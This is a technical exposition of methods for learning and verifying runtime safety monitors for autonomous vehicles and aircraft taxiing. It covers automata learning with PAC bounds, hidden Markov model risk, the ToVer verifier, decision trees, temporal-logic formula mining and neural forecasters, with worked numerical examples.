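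### Random tests in place of a perfect teacher

Angluin's 1988 paper proposes a substitute for the equivalence query. The learner draws random traces with their correct verdicts and checks whether the proposed DFA gives the same verdicts. Any trace on which they differ serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the learner stops and returns the DFA.

For the $i$-th equivalence query, the number of random traces is

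$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta) + i\ln 2}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil.$$

As in the earlier bound, a DFA with an error above $\varepsilon$ passes all $q_i$ tests with probability less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i} \;\le\; e^{-\varepsilon q_i} \;\le\; \delta\,2^{-i}.$$

The learner returns a bad DFA only if a bad DFA passes the tests at some stage. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most $\delta(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots) = \delta$. This turns exact learning into PAC learning with respect to the distribution from which the tests are drawn.

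The number of tests grows with $i$ because the number of DFAs the learner will propose isn't known in advance. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, a fixed 461 tests would hold the risk of accepting a bad proposal to 1% at each stage, but over 50 bad proposals the total risk could reach about 40%. Angluin's formula gives 530 tests at the first stage, 600 at the second and about 69 more at each later stage. For a five-state target, which needs at most five proposals, the total is at most 3,345. This total doesn't depend on the size of the alphabet, whereas the passive bound for five-state DFAs rose to 4.9 million traces with 6,144 symbols. The learner needs fewer tests because it also makes membership queries, whose number does grow with the alphabet.

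The example with one dangerous trace also shows how much weaker the PAC guarantee is. Angluin describes a PAC learner that draws random traces and, if none requires an alarm, guesses that an arbitrary unseen trace is the dangerous one. This guess satisfies the PAC requirement because a dangerous trace missing from the sample is probably rare, but the learner has learned nothing about the hazard.

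Chen and colleagues use the same formula to check programs. Their learner builds a DFA that describes which sequences of branch decisions a program can take. To answer a membership query, they must determine whether some input drives the program through a particular sequence, which a constraint solver can usually do. The equivalence query is undecidable in general, so they sample instead. Their procedure may run forever if no finite automaton describes the possible sequences. A monitor for traces of bounded length avoids this problem, because every finite set of traces has a DFA.

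Random tests suit a simulator because every run supplies a trace and an outcome. But the outcome of one run is not always the correct verdict. If the ideal monitor disagrees with 2% of outcomes, a first round of 530 tests will produce about 11 false counterexamples, and L\* would reject that monitor and keep adding states. The tests therefore need a verdict that depends only on the trace.

### Why a simulator cannot easily answer a membership query

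L\* chooses which trace to query, but an engineer can't enter a trace directly into a simulator. The simulator takes starting conditions, such as position and weather, and produces the observations. Some requested traces may be impossible, such as one that requires skid marks where the runway has none. Angluin noticed a similar difficulty with medical images. A system that needs an expert's verdict on a certain kind of tumour may be unable to generate a realistic X-ray of one. She suggests queries about whole sets of cases, in a higher-level language. For TaxiNet, a query might be whether all runs on cloudy mornings are safe, and VerifAI could search for an exception.

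Engineers can also run the simulator repeatedly and wait for the requested trace. If all traces of ten yes-or-no observations are equally likely, a particular one appears about once in 1,000 runs. Painting skid marks onto the simulated runway to force the trace would be quicker, but it may give the wrong answer, because marks in arbitrary places would lack the relationship to the aircraft's position that skid marks have in service.

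Even when a run produces the queried trace, the answer may be random. For example, 7% of the runs with that trace may be unsafe and the rest safe. L\* enters the answer in its table permanently, and a wrong entry can split one state into two. The engineers can instead ask whether the trace's risk is above a threshold, which has a fixed answer, but estimating the risk takes many runs. Suppose the learner asks 1,000 such questions, every true risk is at least five percentage points from the threshold, and the engineers want a 95% chance that all the answers are right. By Hoeffding's inequality, each question then needs about 2,000 matching runs. If one run in 1,000 matches, a single membership query takes about two million runs, or nearly two years of simulated taxiing.

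### Calculating the answer from a probabilistic model

The same question can be answered without sampling from a probabilistic model of the system. A hidden Markov model, one common kind, consists of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and an observation for each state. Several states can share an observation, so the monitor can't always identify which state the system is in.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, by Luko van der Maas and Sebastian Junges, illustrates this with a car that can be on a dry road, on an icy patch or off the road. Its sensor detects a dry road but gives the same reading, "icy", for the other two states. From a dry road, the car reaches an icy patch with probability 9/10 and drifts off the road with probability 1/10. From an icy patch, it returns to a dry road with probability 1/2, stays on ice with probability 1/4 and drifts off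 with probability 1/4. Once the car has left the road, it stays off.

The risk of a trace $\tau$ is an average over the paths $\pi$ that could have produced it, as for the ideal monitor:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{\pi} \Pr(\pi \mid \tau)\; r(\text{last state of } \pi).$$

Here $r$ assigns a danger value to each state. In the car example, $r$ is 1 when the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. For prediction, $r$ can be the probability of reaching a bad state within the next few steps.

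A program calculates the risk by updating the probability of each state after every observation. After "dry, icy", the car is on ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1, so the risk is 10%. A second "icy" can occur with the car still on ice, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$, or off the road, which has probability $0.225 + 0.1 = 0.325$. The risk is therefore $0.325/0.55 = 13/22$, or 59%. With a threshold of 25%, the monitor should raise an alarm on the second trace but not on the first.

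Dividing by 0.55, the probability of the whole trace, matters because without it a sufficiently rare trace would count as harmless even if every run with that trace ended in a crash. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, states the learning problem more generally, with a distribution over system behaviours, a noisy mapping from behaviours to observations, and a danger for each behaviour. The formula on his slide multiplies these three for each behaviour and compares the sum with the threshold, but doesn't divide by the probability of the trace. Taken literally, it would give 0.325 here instead of 0.59.

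### Choices without probabilities

A hidden Markov model needs a probability for every event, but engineers often don't have these probabilities. Junges and colleagues therefore apply active learning to Markov decision processes, in which some steps are choices without known probabilities. Torfah's example is again an aircraft landing among ground vehicles.

In the icy road example, suppose the chance of drifting off a dry segment is 10% if the driver coasts and 30% if the driver brakes, and nobody knows how often drivers brake. After "dry, icy", the risk lies between 10% and 30%. A cautious membership query uses the worst case, 30%, so the monitor must now raise the alarm at the first icy reading.

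Ten such decisions can produce 1,024 different estimates, and a program that tracks all of them soon runs out of memory. Model checking avoids this by using a model that follows the requested trace and returns to the beginning whenever the system would produce a different observation. Of the 40 cars in the original example, 18 would be back on a dry road at the third step, so they restart. Of the other 22, 13 would be off the road, which gives the same 13/22 as before. When some choices are unknown, standard algorithms find the ones that maximise this probability. Torfah says this approach reduces the complexity from exponential to polynomial.

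Junges and colleagues thus calculate the answers to membership queries but, according to van der Maas and Junges, still test for equivalence by sampling. They learn decision trees instead of automata and refine them with the counterexamples. Their paper reports accurate monitors in initial experiments but does not prove that a finished monitor is right on every trace.

### Proving a monitor correct

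For hidden Markov models, van der Maas and Junges replace the sampled equivalence query with a proof. They set two thresholds, $\lambda_s \le \lambda_u$, and a maximum trace length $h$. A correct monitor raises an alarm on every possible trace of up to $h$ observations with a risk above $\lambda_u$, and on none with a risk below $\lambda_s$. It may do either in between. (A missed alarm here means silence on a trace with a risk above $\lambda_u$, even if a particular run with that trace ends well.)

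On the icy road, the DFA that raises an alarm after two consecutive icy readings is correct for a threshold of 25% and traces of up to three observations. It is the same three-state machine as in the seven-trace example, with ice in place of skid marks. The riskiest trace that raises no alarm is "dry, icy", with a risk of 10%.

Larger models have too many traces to check one at a time, so the verifier uses the restart method to search for a missed alarm. At each step, the search chooses which observation must come next instead of following a given trace. It looks for a trace on which the monitor is silent and the risk exceeds the threshold. If none exists, the monitor misses no alarms. A second search looks for false alarms in much the same way.

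Finding the riskiest trace is much harder than calculating the risk of a single trace, because at each step the search must choose the same next observation whatever hidden state the system is in. Otherwise it would be following several traces at once. Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking a monitor is coNP-complete. One misclassified trace is enough to show quickly that a monitor is wrong, but no known method can always confirm in polynomial time that a monitor is correct. Their proof encodes logical formulas as Markov models. Each trace assigns true or false to the variables, and its risk equals the share of the formula's clauses that this assignment satisfies. Finding the riskiest trace therefore means finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, which is a well-known hard problem. Even getting arbitrarily close to the highest risk is intractable.

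The prototype, ToVer, nevertheless handles some large cases. The table gives the time for each search on monitors that turned out to be correct:

| Benchmark | States in model | Possible observations | States in monitor | Maximum length | No missed alarms | No false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 132 | 72 | 31 | 10 | 6 s | 6 s |
| Evade | 385 | 325 | 288 | 9 | 80 s | 79 s |
| Airport | 128 | 32 | 394 | 10 | 21 min | 8 min |
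| Hidden-Incentive | 397 | 100 | 257 | 10 | 20 min | 82 min |
| Snakes and Ladders | 101 | 4 | 489 | 16 | 24 min | 81 min |
| Icy road | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Icy road | 3 | 2 | 2 | 25 | under 1 s | 21 min |

The proof for Refuel covers about $10^{22}$ traces. Checking them individually at a billion per second would take more than 300,000 years. But the number of traces is a poor guide to difficulty. The icy-road model has only three states, yet extending its traces from 10 to 25 observations raised the time for one search from under a second to 21 minutes.

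### Learning with the verifier as teacher

ToVer combines L\* with both kinds of equivalence check. It first samples up to 100 traces for each threshold, because early proposals contain many errors and a few samples are often enough to find one. It runs the slower proof only if sampling finds no error.

Van der Maas and Junges compared this with a version of L\* that relied on sampling alone, with up to 100,000 traces per check. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the sampled version returned a monitor that missed alarms, but none of its monitors raised false alarms. This doesn't contradict the PAC guarantee, because 100,000 random traces without an error show only that the error rate is below about 0.003%, at 95% confidence. The missed traces were presumably rarer than that. Every monitor that ToVer finished was correct, although some runs hit the time limit.

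Neither method was consistently faster, but ToVer's monitors were usually at least 1.5 times smaller. Separating the two thresholds made them another two to five times smaller. The monitor then had to raise an alarm above a risk of 35% and stay silent below 10%. More DFAs count as correct with this gap, so the learner can stop sooner. The gap also made ToVer faster than sampling on three of the benchmark families, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

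### When the model is wrong

ToVer's proofs hold only relative to the model. If the chance of drifting off a dry segment is really 30% instead of 10%, the true risk after "dry, icy" is 30%. At a 25% threshold, the verified monitor should raise an alarm on this trace but never does. The proof doesn't reveal the error because it is still valid for the old model.

A wrong model can also rule out traces that do occur. L\* can query any sequence of observations, including ones that are impossible under the model, and ToVer returns "no alarm" for these. Van der Maas and Junges call this an arbitrary design decision. For a monitor in service, an alarm seems safer, since observing a trace that the model rules out is good evidence that the model is wrong. ToVer also returns "no alarm" for traces longer than the limit, where an alarm again seems safer. With a limit of 10 observations, the proof covers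 only the start of a run, and Van der Maas and Junges leave very long traces to future work.

Engineers therefore have to justify the model separately. Its probabilities must include how often the perception network errs under each condition. For TaxiNet, nobody knew these error rates before the simulations. Skurka and colleagues learn the model from recorded runs and use intervals instead of exact probabilities, which reintroduces sampling error at an earlier stage.

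## Decision trees and temporal-logic formulas

ToVer needs a probabilistic model of the system. Without one, a learner has to work from a table of labelled windows. Torfah and colleagues learned decision trees from such a table for TaxiNet. A person can trace any alarm from a tree back through the tests that led to it. Temporal-logic formulas are also readable, and a single operator in them can cover a whole stretch of time.

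### Growing a tree from windows

A tree learner treats each window as a flat list of numbers, one for every feature at every time step. In Cluitmans's windows, for example, one of the 25 numbers is the distance three steps ago between the car's front left corner and the parked car. Each question in the tree compares one number with a threshold. Only thresholds between two recorded values matter, so 10,000 windows allow at most 25 × 9,999, or about 250,000, different questions.

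The usual learner is greedy. It picks the question that best separates safe from unsafe windows, splits the table by the answer, and repeats this on each part. Cluitmans measures the separation with the Gini impurity, the probability that two windows picked at random from a group have different labels. If a share $p$ of the group is unsafe, the impurity is $2p(1-p)$. Suppose a TaxiNet table contains 1,000 windows:

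| Conditions | Windows | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky, afternoon | 200 | 80 |
| Clear sky, morning | 200 | 2 |
| Cloudy, afternoon | 300 | 5 |
| Cloudy, morning | 300 | 13 |

The impurity of the whole table is 0.180. Splitting on the time of day lowers the average impurity to 0.170, and splitting on the sky lowers it to 0.165, so the learner splits on the sky first. It then splits the clear windows by time of day, which isolates the clear afternoons.

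This tree still never raises an alarm, because each leaf takes the majority label of its windows and 120 of the 200 clear-afternoon windows are safe. If a missed alarm counts five times as much as a false alarm, the 80 unsafe windows weigh 400 and the safe ones 120, so the leaf's label changes to "alarm". In this example, the weights change only that label and leave the tree's questions the same. The tree then catches 80 of the 100 unsafe windows and raises 120 false alarms.

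### Greedy and optimal trees

A greedy learner chooses one question at a time and never revises its choice, so it can miss a pattern that only two questions together reveal. Suppose the aircraft leaves the runway when it starts left of the centreline and points left, or starts right and points right. In a table with 100 windows for each of the four combinations, half the windows on each side are unsafe, and so are half the windows with each heading, so neither question lowers the impurity on its own. If 105 of the 200 cloudy windows happen to be unsafe, the greedy learner chooses the question about clouds first. With a depth limit of two, it can then add only one question on each branch and still gets nearly half the windows wrong, while the best tree of depth two makes no errors.

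An optimal learner finds this tree because it searches all trees up to a given depth for the one with the lowest weighted number of training errors. The amount of computation grows quickly. The coarse TaxiNet encoding has 34 yes-or-no questions about the time, the weather and the starting position, and ten steps of skid-mark data add ten more. A depth-five search over these 44 questions may have to consider $44^5$, or 165 million, sequences of questions, each with every combination of answers. Ten times as many questions would multiply that number by 100,000.

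The depth limit also determines how much data the monitor needs. A tree of depth $d$ asks at most $2^d-1$ questions and has at most $2^d$ leaves, so with 44 possible questions there are at most

$$44^{\,2^d-1}\cdot 2^{\,2^d}$$

trees. With one window from each of 500 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, the PAC bound on the error of a tree that fits every label is 7.3% for depth three, 14.5% for depth four and 28.8% for depth five. Each extra level roughly doubles it. If no tree fits every label, the agnostic guarantee applies to the tree with the fewest training errors, which a greedy learner may not find. A test on fresh runs works for both kinds of tree.

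Decision trees have no concise way to express conditions over time. Checking for skid marks at all ten steps of a window takes ten tests, so a tree of depth five can't do it. It can test the oldest and newest steps instead, which works nearly as well if the marks come in long stretches.

### The TaxiNet monitors

Torfah and colleagues used an optimal tree learner for the two TaxiNet monitors described earlier, with weights that penalized missed alarms more heavily. The first monitor, which had no skid-mark data, took one-step windows as input and raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons. It raised far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. Although the monitor received no data about shadows, the tree captured the conditions behind the problem that Fremont and colleagues had diagnosed by hand.

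The first monitor's inputs, such as the weather and the starting position, hardly change during a run, so it mostly determines at the start whether TaxiNet should steer at all and cannot react to anything further down the runway. The second monitor could react to such things because it also received ten steps of skid-mark data.

The case study describes this behaviour and shows example runs in which the aircraft stays closer to the centreline with a monitor than without one. It gives no error rates, so it is unknown how often either monitor misses a departure or interrupts a safe run. The agreement with the earlier diagnosis is good evidence that the tree identifies a real cause, but it doesn't replace a test on fresh runs.

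### Retraining on counterexamples

The team found the skid-mark problem by running TaxiNet with its first monitor and looking at the remaining failures. Counterexample-guided refinement automates part of this process. A learner trains a monitor, a tester runs it on new simulations, and the windows it misclassifies go into the training table for the next round. Cluitmans adapted such a loop from earlier work by Torfah and others. In each of 50 cycles, he simulated 2,000 new runs and trained a new greedy tree on all the accumulated data. The car braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm.

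In his easiest scenario, a parked car is ahead of the moving one, and the monitor receives an input for whether they are in the same lane, which in this scenario always means a collision. The tree needed to test only that input, and no collisions occurred. In the next scenario, the cars start in random lanes and the monitor receives only distances, speeds and the steering angle. The share of runs with a collision dropped to almost zero after about 20 cycles, while the share with an alarm stayed fairly stable. At the same time as the drop, the tree suddenly grew by about 70 nodes. Over the whole experiment, it grew from 133 to 213 nodes.

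The loop made the monitor worse in the hardest scenario, where the car pulls out from a parking space behind the parked car. Collisions remained rare, but in some of the later cycles the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting and considers the early monitors better than the late ones. The choice of counterexamples may also have contributed. He counts both missed and false alarms as counterexamples, but says he can't check whether an alarm was false, because the simulator can't replay the same run without the braking. If the loop mainly adds missed alarms, the share of unsafe windows in the table keeps rising and the trees raise more and more alarms.

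A loop like this needs a rule for when to stop. In a conformance test, the engineers run each candidate on fresh simulations and accept it only if its error rate is below a limit by a sufficient margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin. With $n$ runs per test and at most $m$ tests, the true rate exceeds the measured one by more than

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

in any of the tests with probability at most $\delta$. For 2,000 runs, 50 cycles and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is 4.2 percentage points. Cluitmans's runs could serve as such a test, because each cycle's runs are new to the monitor that they test and only later supply training data. A cycle without a single collision would support a stronger conclusion. By the calculation used earlier for tests without errors, the true collision rate would be below 0.35%, even after allowing for 50 cycles.

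The test protects against a bad final monitor, but it can't ensure that the loop produces a good one. The first TaxiNet monitor's features can't distinguish a window on the skid marks from an earlier window in the same run, when the aircraft was still safe. Adding thousands of these counterexamples only adds conflicting labels, so someone has to notice that a feature is missing.

### Letting several trees vote

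In the conference proceedings *Runtime Verification* (Katsaros and Nenzi, 2023), Torfah, Joshi and four co-authors point out that some learners can't handle the large training sets that a strong PAC guarantee needs. They propose training several monitors and combining them. The monitors can be combined by majority vote or with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which monitor to rely on. They prove that an upper bound on the ensemble's risk falls exponentially with the number of monitors.

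Learning several trees from separate samples may save computation, but it takes more data. Suppose five trees of depth five are learned from separate random samples, and each has a 20% chance of an error above 1%. The chance that all five exceed 1% error is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. By the PAC bound, this takes about 70,600 traces in total. A single tree reaches the same confidence with about 14,800, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. But an optimal tree learner may handle five small tables much more easily than one large one. The engineers still have to find out which of the five trees has an error of at most 1%.

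A majority vote avoids this choice, but its error falls exponentially only if the monitors err independently of each other. If each of $k$ monitors errs with probability $r < \tfrac12$, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

$$\Pr[\text{majority wrong}] \le e^{-2k(1/2-r)^2}.$$

With $r = 20\%$, the exact error is 1.2% for 11 monitors and 0.1% for 21.

Training each monitor on its own runs does not make the monitors' errors independent in this sense, because some traces are harder than others for all of them. Suppose a newly trained monitor errs with probability 5% on four fifths of traces and with probability 80% on the rest. Its average error is again 20%. A vote of 11 such monitors is almost always right on the easy traces and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so the ensemble errs on 19.8% of traces, and adding more monitors would not help. Voting removes errors that come from individual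 training samples, but it reinforces any mistake that most of the monitors share, including mistakes caused by a missing observation.

If the monitors' errors are not independent, there is still a weaker guarantee that the majority vote's error is at most twice the monitors' average error, because at least half the monitors are wrong whenever the majority vote is wrong.

### Searching for a formula

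Nesterini and colleagues learn formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how real-valued quantities behave over time. STL formulas are built from comparisons, such as "the image contains fewer than 38 black pixels", using "and", "not" and time operators such as the diamond ("at some moment") and the box ("always"). As with the TaxiNet requirement, each formula has a margin on each trace, and the monitor raises an alarm when the margin is negative.

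The engineers choose a grammar for the formulas the search may build, so they can limit the formulas to quantities they understand. In the experiments, the grammar allowed up to seven operators and comparisons in total per formula. The search starts with a random formula whose thresholds and times are blank, and a numerical optimiser fills them in. In each round, the search replaces a random part of the formula with a new random one, and the optimiser fills in the numbers again.

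It keeps the new formula if the cost falls. If the cost rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the formula with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ decreases over time. For a rise of 0.2, this probability is 82% at $T = 1$ and 14% at $T = 0.1$. Early on, the search can therefore escape a poor formula by moving through worse ones. Later, it makes smaller changes and is less likely to accept a worse formula. It stops after 50 rounds, or earlier if the cost falls to 0.05, and returns the best formula found.

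The cost adds up one amount for false alarms and one for missed alarms. For a set $Y$ of misclassified traces from a class of $n$ traces, with margins $\rho(y)$, the amount is

$$\mu(Y,n) = \frac{|Y|}{n} + \frac12\cdot\frac{\sum_{y\in Y}|\rho(y)|}{|Y|} + \begin{cases}2 & \text{if } |Y|/n > 0.7\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the miss rate or the false alarm rate. Both rates have equal weight, so one missed alarm counts as much as 5.7 false alarms if 15% of runs are unsafe, and as much as 19 if 5% are unsafe. This is the fallback ratio from the discussion of costs. The general problem definition allows different cost functions for the two errors, but the experiments use the same one for both.

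The second term penalises errors with large margins. Nesterini and colleagues scale all quantities to lie between 0 and 1, so this term is at most 0.5. Because it is an average, an extra error can make a formula look better. If a formula misses one of 30 unsafe traces by a margin of 0.4, the sum is $0.033 + 0.2 = 0.233$. If it also misses a second trace by a margin close to zero, the sum falls to $0.067 + 0.1 = 0.167$.

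The last term prevents the search from settling on a monitor that never raises an alarm. Such a monitor misses every unsafe trace and has a cost of at least 3, while any formula with both error rates at or below 70% has a cost of at most 2.4. The jump at 70% also makes the cost harder to minimise.

For each monitor, the team mined ten formulas, each from its own batch of 200 runs. They combined the verdicts either by adding the ten margins or by using the verdict of the formula with the largest absolute margin. If two formulas have a margin of 0.1 and a third has $-0.5$, a majority vote accepts the trace, but both of the team's rules raise an alarm.

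### Formulas against trees

In the lead-follower case, described earlier, a self-driving car has to stay between 5 and 15 metres behind another car, and dark boxes beside the road can confuse its vision system. In the traffic-cone case, a car has to change lanes before it touches the cones in front of a broken-down vehicle. Each case had 2,000 runs for training and 400 for testing. About 15% of the lead-follower runs and 5% of the traffic-cone runs were unsafe. The monitors had to predict violations 100 steps ahead.

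The comparison included an ensemble of ten decision trees with a majority vote and two older STL learners. One of these builds trees with formulas at the nodes, and the other tries out formulas systematically. The table gives each method's accuracy, its recall (the share of unsafe runs caught) and the time to train ten monitors:

| Method | Lead-follower: accuracy | Recall | Training | Traffic cones: accuracy | Recall | Training |
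|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined formulas, sum of margins | 0.95 | 0.77 | 16 h | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.3 h |
| Mined formulas, largest margin | 0.95 | 0.77 | 16 h | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.3 h |
| Decision trees, majority vote | 0.83 | 0 | 0.97 h | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.14 h |
| Trees of formulas | 0.83 | 0 | under 1 s | 0.94 | 0 | under 1 s |
| Systematic formula search | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1.8 h | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.5 h |

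In the lead-follower case, the mined formulas raised only about three false alarms on the 331 safe runs. The test had only 69 unsafe runs, so the formulas' true recall could plausibly be anywhere between 66% and 85%. The decision trees never raised an alarm.

The formulas performed less consistently in the traffic-cone case. With the sum of margins, they caught about 23 of roughly 24 unsafe runs, but their average accuracy of 0.93 was slightly lower than that of a monitor that never raises an alarm. That accuracy implies an average of about 27 false alarms per test. If all ten repetitions of the experiment had been alike, the average precision of 0.81 would imply only about five, so some repetitions must have produced many more false alarms than others. Results varied even more with the rule that follows the largest margin.

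Performance remained good when the team changed the share of unsafe runs or the prediction horizon. In the traffic-cone case, results were similar even when only 2.5% of runs, about five per batch, were unsafe. Predicting 50 steps ahead instead of 100 gave perfect results in that case, but Nesterini and colleagues suspect that 50 steps may be too few to avoid the crash.

The comparison is weak evidence about whether formulas are better monitors than trees, because the two kinds of learner had different tasks. The formulas were applied to each run from its start up to 100 steps before its end, with one label per run. The trees were applied to windows of 15 steps, the longest tested length for which training finished, and each window had its own label. If a lead-follower run ends at the moment of the violation, only one of its roughly 1,700 windows contains the violation. Unsafe windows could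 then be rarer than 1 in 10,000, even though 15% of the runs were unsafe.

The trees also minimised plain misclassification, and with so few unsafe windows, the best way to do that is never to raise an alarm. Nesterini and colleagues suggest that this explains why all three older methods failed. Trees can be trained with other objectives, however. Torfah and colleagues weighted the errors for TaxiNet, and the ensemble paper in Katsaros and Nenzi's volume includes a weight for missed alarms in its definition of the learning problem. A fairer experiment would give the trees such weights and the same labels as the formulas. The majority vote may have made the problem worse, since it discards any alarm raised by only a minority of the trees.

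### What the mined formulas check

Nesterini and colleagues print one formula for each case. The lead-follower formula is

$$\Diamond_{[321,\infty)}\,\Box\,(\text{black pixels} < 37.6),$$

and they interpret it as a requirement that the number of black pixels stay below 38 after at least 321 steps, so that the car doesn't get too close to a black object. The traffic-cone formula contains a condition that is never true, that the image has fewer than zero orange pixels. Without it, the formula becomes

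$$\Box\,\Diamond\,(\text{size of second-largest box} \ge 373.9),$$

where the boxes are those that the network draws around the cones it detects.

Both formulas simplify further on a finite trace. "From some step on, the condition always holds" is true exactly when the condition holds at the last step, because "from some step on" can start there. The same is true of "at every step, the condition holds then or later". The traffic-cone formula therefore depends only on whether the second-largest box is big enough in the last observation. The lead-follower formula depends on the number of black pixels in the last observation and whether the trace has reached step 321. A decision tree with a one-step window could test the same box size or pixel count in a single node. If the other formulas resemble these two, the short windows were probably not the trees' main disadvantage.

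The published error rates don't carry over to continuous monitoring on the road. In the test, each monitor gave one verdict per run, exactly 100 steps before the end. A monitor in a car has to give a verdict at every step, before anyone knows when the run will end. By the usual rules for finite traces, the lead-follower formula would raise an alarm throughout the first 321 steps, since "at some moment after step 321" is false if there is no such moment yet. The traffic-cone formula would probably raise an alarm whenever the cones are still far away and their boxes small. Trace length may even have indicated the label in the test, because runs that end in a crash can be shorter than safe ones.

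Mining the ten lead-follower formulas took about 16 times as long as training the ten trees. If every search used all 50 rounds, each candidate formula took just under two minutes, mostly because the optimiser evaluates it many times on 200 long traces. Engineers run the mining only once, before the monitor goes into service.

In return they get shorter monitors. The lead-follower trees had between one and two hundred nodes, while no formula had more than seven operators and comparisons. But the monitor consists of ten formulas, and an alarm depends on the sum of their margins. To explain an alarm, an engineer has to work out all ten margins and see which outweighed the others. Nesterini and colleagues judged readability themselves and plan to test whether people who didn't help define the grammar can understand the formulas.

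## Neural classifiers and learned Markov models

People can read a decision tree or a formula, but someone must first choose which tests the tree may use or which grammar the formula must follow. A neural network requires neither choice and combines all the numbers in a window in whatever way reduces its training errors, but the result is hard to read.

### From a window to an alarm

The network receives the window as a list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The last layer produces one number $z$, which the logistic function turns into a risk score between 0 and 1:

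$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For example, $z=-2$ gives a score of 12% and $z=0$ gives 50%. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each trace is $-\ln$ of the probability the network gave to the correct label. At a score of 12%, an unsafe trace has a loss of 2.1 and a safe one has a loss of 0.13. If 30 of 100 runs with the same trace are unsafe, their total loss is smallest at a score of 30%, which is also the ideal monitor's estimate. The network can therefore learn from conflicting labels without disambiguation. But with limited data, large networks often produce scores too close to 0 or 1, as naive Bayes classifiers do, so it is safer to set the threshold on held-out unsafe traces.

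### Neural predictive monitoring

Luca Bortolussi, Francesca Cairoli and colleagues developed neural predictive monitoring. Its first version needed the system's full state. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021), Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti extended it to noisy and incomplete observations. In one of their six simulated systems, the monitor must predict whether a pendulum balanced on a cart will tilt by 30 degrees or more, given only a noisy measurement of the pendulum's energy.

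They compared two designs. The end-to-end network maps the observations directly to a verdict. The two-step design uses one network to reconstruct the hidden states and a second to classify them. The second network is first trained on true states, which differ from the reconstructions it later receives, so the team trained both networks together as a last step. Training takes about 40 minutes in total for the two-step design, compared with 15 for the end-to-end network.

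Each system had 50,000 independent training sequences, a hundred times the number of runs behind the TaxiNet monitors. The two-step design was usually slightly more accurate. On 10,000 test sequences per system, it made these errors:

| System | What the monitor observes, with noise | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 91 | 66 |
| Coupled oscillators | 2 of 4 variables | 17 | 15 |
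| Three water tanks | All 3 levels | 56 | 51 |
| Enzyme reactions | 6 of 7 variables | 52 | 24 |
| Helicopter | Altitude, 1 of 28 variables | 8 | 8 |

On the sixth system, a model of a nerve cell, it raised 234 false alarms. These figures are counts, and the miss rate depends on how many sequences were unsafe. If 5% of the pendulum sequences were unsafe, 91 missed alarms would mean a miss rate of 18%. The networks choose the more likely label, which amounts to a threshold of 50% and gives missed alarms and false alarms equal weight. Cairoli and colleagues call missed alarms the most problematic errors for safety, so a lower threshold for raising an alarm would suit their view better.

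A verdict takes about a millionth of a second on a graphics processor, so latency is not an obstacle. The systems are easier than TaxiNet in one important way: their dynamics are deterministic, so the current state determines whether a violation follows, and one simulation gives the correct label.

### Forecasting a distance

Sharifi and colleagues forecast the safety metric itself rather than a yes-or-no label. For an aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, the metric is the true offset minus 5 metres, and a violation occurs when it reaches zero. Forecasting the metric preserves the difference between an aircraft that stays 10 centimetres inside the limit and one that stays on the centreline, which would both get the same label.

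Their networks forecast a probability distribution for each future step, and the monitor uses its upper tail. Suppose the forecast offset in three seconds follows a normal distribution with mean 3.5 metres and standard deviation 0.8 metres. A monitor that uses the 95% quantile, 4.8 metres, raises no alarm, but one that uses the 99% quantile, 5.4 metres, does. Choosing a quantile sets a risk threshold, because the 99% quantile exceeds the limit exactly when the probability of a violation at that step exceeds 1%.

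Sharifi (2024), in the thesis *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, compares four kinds of forecaster on aircraft taxiing and on lane keeping by a car. One measure is the $F_3$ score, which in terms of counts is

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,C}{10\,C + 9\,M + A},$$

where $C$ is the number of correct alarms, $M$ of missed alarms and $A$ of false alarms. A missed alarm thus counts as much as nine false ones. The most accurate forecaster for imminent violations was the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that combines fixed conditions such as the weather with measurements that change over time. Its latency was acceptable in both case studies. In the taxiing study, latency was lowest for forecasters that output the whole future sequence at once. Forecasters that predict one step at a time also feed each prediction into the next, so their errors can accumulate.

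Unlike the TaxiNet monitors, the forecasters receive past values of the safety metric, which Sharifi and colleagues calculate from GPS positions. An aircraft would need equally accurate positioning on board to use such a monitor. It could then also simply check its current offset, though the forecast would still add warning time.

### Why learning bounds say little about large networks

A network with 50,000 32-bit weights is one of at most $2^{1{,}600{,}000}$ networks. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the PAC bound for a network that fits every label is 111 million traces. With 50,000 traces, the bound on error is below 100% only for networks with fewer than about 2,250 weights.

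Counting every possible setting of the weights is crude, but using the VC dimension instead helps little, because for common kinds of network it grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. If the VC dimension is 50,000, the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues means that no learner can guarantee an error of at most 1% for every target and distribution from fewer than about 156,000 traces. A bound that depends only on the class of networks has to allow for the worst overfitting, but labels from a real system usually follow patterns that are much easier to learn. Bounds that depend on the particular trained weights can be tighter.

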